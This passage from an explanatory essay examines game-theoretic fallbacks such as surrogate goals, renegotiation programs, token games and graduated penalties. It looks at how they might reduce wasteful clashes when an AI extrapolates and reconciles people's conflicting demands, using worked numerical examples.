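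An older version of the idea changes what the bargainer wants. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. An agent adds a "surrogate" goal to its successor's goals, so that people who want to threaten the successor will threaten this goal instead of anything the agent originally cared about. This is awkward for an extrapolation procedure, which is meant to find out what people want. If Ana sincerely came to want some pointless object never to exist, the AI would have to satisfy a wish she had adopted only for protection. If it ignored the wish, threats to create the object would not work, and Ben would go back to threatening what she originally cared about.

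### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the fallback into the commitment itself. Their players submit programs that can read one another. A renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It contains an ordinary demand, such as 70 units.
2. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it makes its ordinary demand.
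3. If both can renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both made their ordinary demands.
4. If those demands clash, it compares the fallbacks that the two programs propose. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the fallback. Otherwise, the clash goes ahead.

The fallback can still be unpleasant. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda in which two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they still make these demands and fail to agree, but they then fight for control without using the device.

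Ben might take advantage of a fallback. Suppose he would yield if there were none, but Ana's program offers 30 units each after a clash. If Ana stands firm, he now gets 30 whether he yields or not, so he may as well demand 70 in case she yields. The agenda proposes that Ana's program work out what Ben would have demanded without a fallback, and withdraw the offer if he demands more than that. If Ana stands firm, demanding 70 would then get him nothing instead of 30.

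They also have to agree on a fallback, and each would prefer a different one. DiGiovanni and his coauthors let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program's set. In the game of chicken, Ana's set can include every outcome that gives Ben exactly 30 and her at least 30, and Ben's can be the same with the roles swapped. The only outcome in both sets is 30 units each, so the programs choose it. Ana loses no bargaining power, because Ben could already have had 30 by giving in. If she also accepted outcomes that gave him 40, he would have a reason to reject the ones she likes best.

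In general, this method guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. If Ana and Ben keep their original demands, the guarantee of 30 raises each person's expected payoff from 42 to 46.8 units. If they adjust freely to the guarantee, both always stand firm and each gets 30.

The guarantee depends on what people can demand. If either person could demand all 100 units, the worst efficient outcome for the other would be zero, and the guarantee would be worthless. A designer could fix this by capping demands. A cap of 70, for example, would guarantee each person 30. In the galaxy example, Ana is guaranteed 50 galaxies and Ben is guaranteed none. This is because Ben has no use for more than 50, so every efficient division gives Ana at least 50, but one efficient division gives her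 all 100.

Even when the guarantee works, the fallback leaves 40 of Ana and Ben's 100 units unused. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that any fixed number of further rounds of renegotiation may barely reduce this waste. Each person may expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offer only tiny improvements until then.

### What people have to believe

The proof shows that, given certain beliefs, each person does at least as well by their own estimate if they add renegotiation to whatever program they were going to use, even if they don't predict one another correctly. Ana must be certain that people who won't renegotiate with her will respond as they would have to her ordinary demand alone. She must also be certain that, if she accepts more fallbacks of the kind described above, Ben won't respond by withdrawing others she would have preferred. The model also assumes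 that people know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit their programs independently.

The agenda questions several of these assumptions. Ben might not examine Ana's program closely. If he notices only that she is the kind of person who uses fallbacks, he may demand more from everyone like her and refuse to use one himself. Ana can't deter him by withdrawing the fallback, because he never wanted it.

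The agenda also reports a flaw in the published algorithm. The algorithm offers the guaranteed minimum to anyone using the same general type of program, so they have little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the researchers had not yet formally confirmed that it does. The original proof therefore doesn't establish Ana's defense against Ben's higher demand, which depends on this proposed repair.

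It is also unclear what it means for a demand to stay the same. The agenda distinguishes two standards. Under "participation independence", Ana demands as much as she would have if Ben had not joined the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", she demands as much as she would have if she had known beforehand he wouldn't join. She can meet the first standard and fail the second if, for instance, she demands 60 units from everybody because she expects most people to join, but would have demanded 50 if she had known Ben would stay out.

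The second standard seems more relevant to an extrapolation procedure. If the designer imposes a fallback on everyone, Ana's demand can't depend on whether Ben joins, but she may still demand more because she knows the fallback exists.

### Improve every outcome in proportion

The 25 units changed Ana and Ben's behavior because they improved only one outcome, which made standing firm more attractive. Improving every outcome in proportion would not change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this with "token games". The players first promise what they will do after each combination of choices. Each then writes down a choice, which has no other meaning, and both reveal them at once. Anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promise, and nobody has to pretend to have different payoffs.

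In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. The table shows each country's payoff.

| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Only one sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Neither sends its navy | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but the formula gives −4. The improvement comes from each country's option to claim the other's established waters as well as the disputed part, which would be a mistake for either acting alone. If both do it and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, more in total than any outcome they would normally reach. A lottery that favors one country two to one gives expected payoffs of 5 and 2.

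Ana and Ben have no unused options like these. Three of their four outcomes already distribute all 100 units, so neither person can gain there unless the other loses. Any proportional change that leaves those three outcomes unchanged must also leave the clash unchanged. Under the conditions in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, side payments wouldn't help either. If Ana valued winning at 71 units instead of 70, a token game with payments would become possible, but it would improve the clash by less than 2 units for her and would not improve it for Ben.

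The same paper avoids this by involving an outsider. Ana and Ben sell a contract that pays the holder all 100 units if they clash and nothing otherwise. A clash still leaves them with nothing from the dispute, so their incentives don't change, but the units no longer go to waste. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at 16% would pay up to 16 units. Ana and Ben split the price, which raises each person's expected total from 42 to 50. They must make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer must have no influence over them, and they must not learn the price until they have finished, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was.

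There may be no outsiders if a procedure includes all of humanity. The paper suggests that groups with separate disputes could exchange contracts instead. If Ana and Ben clash, their units go to Cal and Dee, who are in a dispute of their own. If Cal and Dee clash, their units go to Ana and Ben. If both pairs clash 16% of the time, each person again expects 50 units. But this assumes that Ana doesn't care what happens to Cal and Dee. If she is glad for them to have the units, a clash is less bad for her, and she may stand firm more often. Goodwill would therefore weaken this arrangement, even though it otherwise makes races less likely.

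The researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine, to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Token games with payments produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods. Allowing players to rule out options that are worse than some random mixture of others raised the chance of finding an improvement by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, depending on the method. The payoffs in these games were random and independent, so we can't infer much from them about how often improvements exist in disputes over a fixed prize. Payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they create more ways to divide the gains.

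### Penalties that grow with the overlap

Incompatible demands also do less damage if a small overlap between them destroys only a small part of the prize. A commenter under *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes a rule for this from an earlier forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Each person first destroys whatever the other takes beyond what their own demand leaves over. They then destroy another half unit of the other's share for every unit they fall short of their own demand.

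Suppose Ana and Ben both demand 51 of the 100 units. Each can keep at most 49, which is 2 short, so each destroys another unit of the other's. They now have 48 each and are 3 short, so the penalty grows again. It settles when both have 47. If Ana demands *x* and Ben demands *y*, their final amounts *a* and *b* satisfy

*a* = (100 − *y*) − 0.5(*y* − *b*) and *b* = (100 − *x*) − 0.5(*x* − *a*).

Solving these gives Ana 200 − *x* − 2*y* and Ben 200 − *y* − 2*x*, as long as neither amount is negative.

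If Ana demands 70 and Ben still demands 51, she ends up with 28 and he ends up with 9. Raising her demand has lost her 19 units and him 38. The rule destroys three units for every unit of overlap. It would save half of the galaxies, leaving Ana with about 33 and Ben with 17. If both demanded 70, it would save nothing.

The second penalty discourages large demands. Without it, if Ben demanded 51, Ana would get 49 however much she demanded, so she might as well demand 70 in case he demanded only 30. The table shows different sizes of this penalty. The last column shows how likely Ben must be to demand 30 rather than 51 for Ana to prefer demanding 70 over demanding 49, assuming nobody gets any unclaimed units.

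| Extra units destroyed per unit of shortfall | Both demand 51 | Ana demands 70, Ben 51 | Asking for 70 pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 each | Ana 49, Ben 30 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 48.3 each | Ana 42, Ben 23 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 47 each | Ana 28, Ben 9 | 50% |
| Any overlap destroys everything | 0 each | 0 each | 70% |

Gentler penalties reduce the loss when demands clash, but like the 25 units, they also make it less risky to demand too much. Graduated penalties therefore work best for people who try to make compatible demands and miss by a little.

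The original post made a stronger claim, that agents could avoid a race by refusing to simulate one another until they had committed. Its author later noticed that an agent might sensibly make an exception for anyone who became immovable without anticipating that exception. The exception would not encourage others to become immovable, but people who became immovable without thinking would still win, so the race might return. The author now defends the rule only as a way to keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

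### Who installs the fallback, and when

If the idealized people must set up a fallback themselves, everyone has to cooperate. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their results to any number of players, but the programs renegotiate only if every program can do so and their sets of fallbacks overlap. If a hundred people each take part with 99% probability, independently, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. If everyone takes part and nobody's demands change, the gain is modest. When a hundred people must settle a single question, the guaranteed minimum of 30 units of satisfaction each raises the average from about 36 to 40.

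If one participant is a fanatic who hates to see heretics prosper, there may be no safe Pareto improvement unless the procedure disregards hostile preferences.

The designer can install the fallback so that it doesn't require everyone to participate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies choices like this, where someone decides which game others will play without knowing how they would play it. Whether a game of chicken is better for two people than receiving $5 each depends on how they would play it, but some games are better than others regardless.

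The AI could first work out what Ana and Ben would demand if a clash really left them with nothing, then carry out the fallback instead if those demands clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when players can credibly reveal what they would have done and commit together to act on it, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever one of the plausible outcomes is wasteful. Revealing this is hard for most players, but an extrapolation procedure already has to model what people would do. The AI could then save the full 100 units, because it doesn't need the parties to agree on how to divide them. But the designer would be choosing the division, as with equal shares.

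The fallback has to be in place before people can make commitments that rule it out. Someone who has bound herself to demand 70 can still accept 30 after a clash, unless she has also bound herself never to accept less than 70, even if the alternative is nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that sensible precautions can also prevent a fallback. In its example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills every human who could have approved a surrogate goal. Similarly, a procedure that delays all commitments by an hour should exempt agreements to a fallback, or people may become bound to their demands first.

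It is less clear whether a fallback must come before every other commitment. The agenda says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them first, because someone who chooses her demands afterwards will bear the loss if a threat is carried out. It also mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument about renegotiation programs still holds when people commit at different times, though this needs checking. If Ana can influence Ben by announcing her program first, she has a reason to hurry even though the program contains a fallback.

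Letting people choose the fallback could also start a second race. In the game of chicken, 40 units remain unused when each person gets 30. Ana would prefer a fallback that gives her all 40, Ben would prefer one that gives them to him, and each might commit to accepting only their favorite. This race is less dangerous if both have already agreed to 30 each as a last resort, but the designer can prevent it by specifying a single fallback.

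People may still respond to a specification they have read. If they know that a clash will leave each of them with 30, insisting on 70 is never worse than yielding, so they have more reason to become stubborn before the procedure idealizes them. To guard against this, the AI would have to work out what each person would demand if nobody had ever planned a fallback. It could run a copy of each person, with the copy believing that a clash would leave everything unused, and withdraw the fallback from anyone who demands more than their copy does.

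This check doesn't have to be perfect. If it catches 90% of inflated demands, someone who inflates a demand can expect only about 3 units from a clash instead of 30. The proportion of people who stand firm then rises from 40% to about 43% at most. But the AI must let the units go to waste when it catches someone. If people expect it to relent, they will behave as though the fallback were unconditional.
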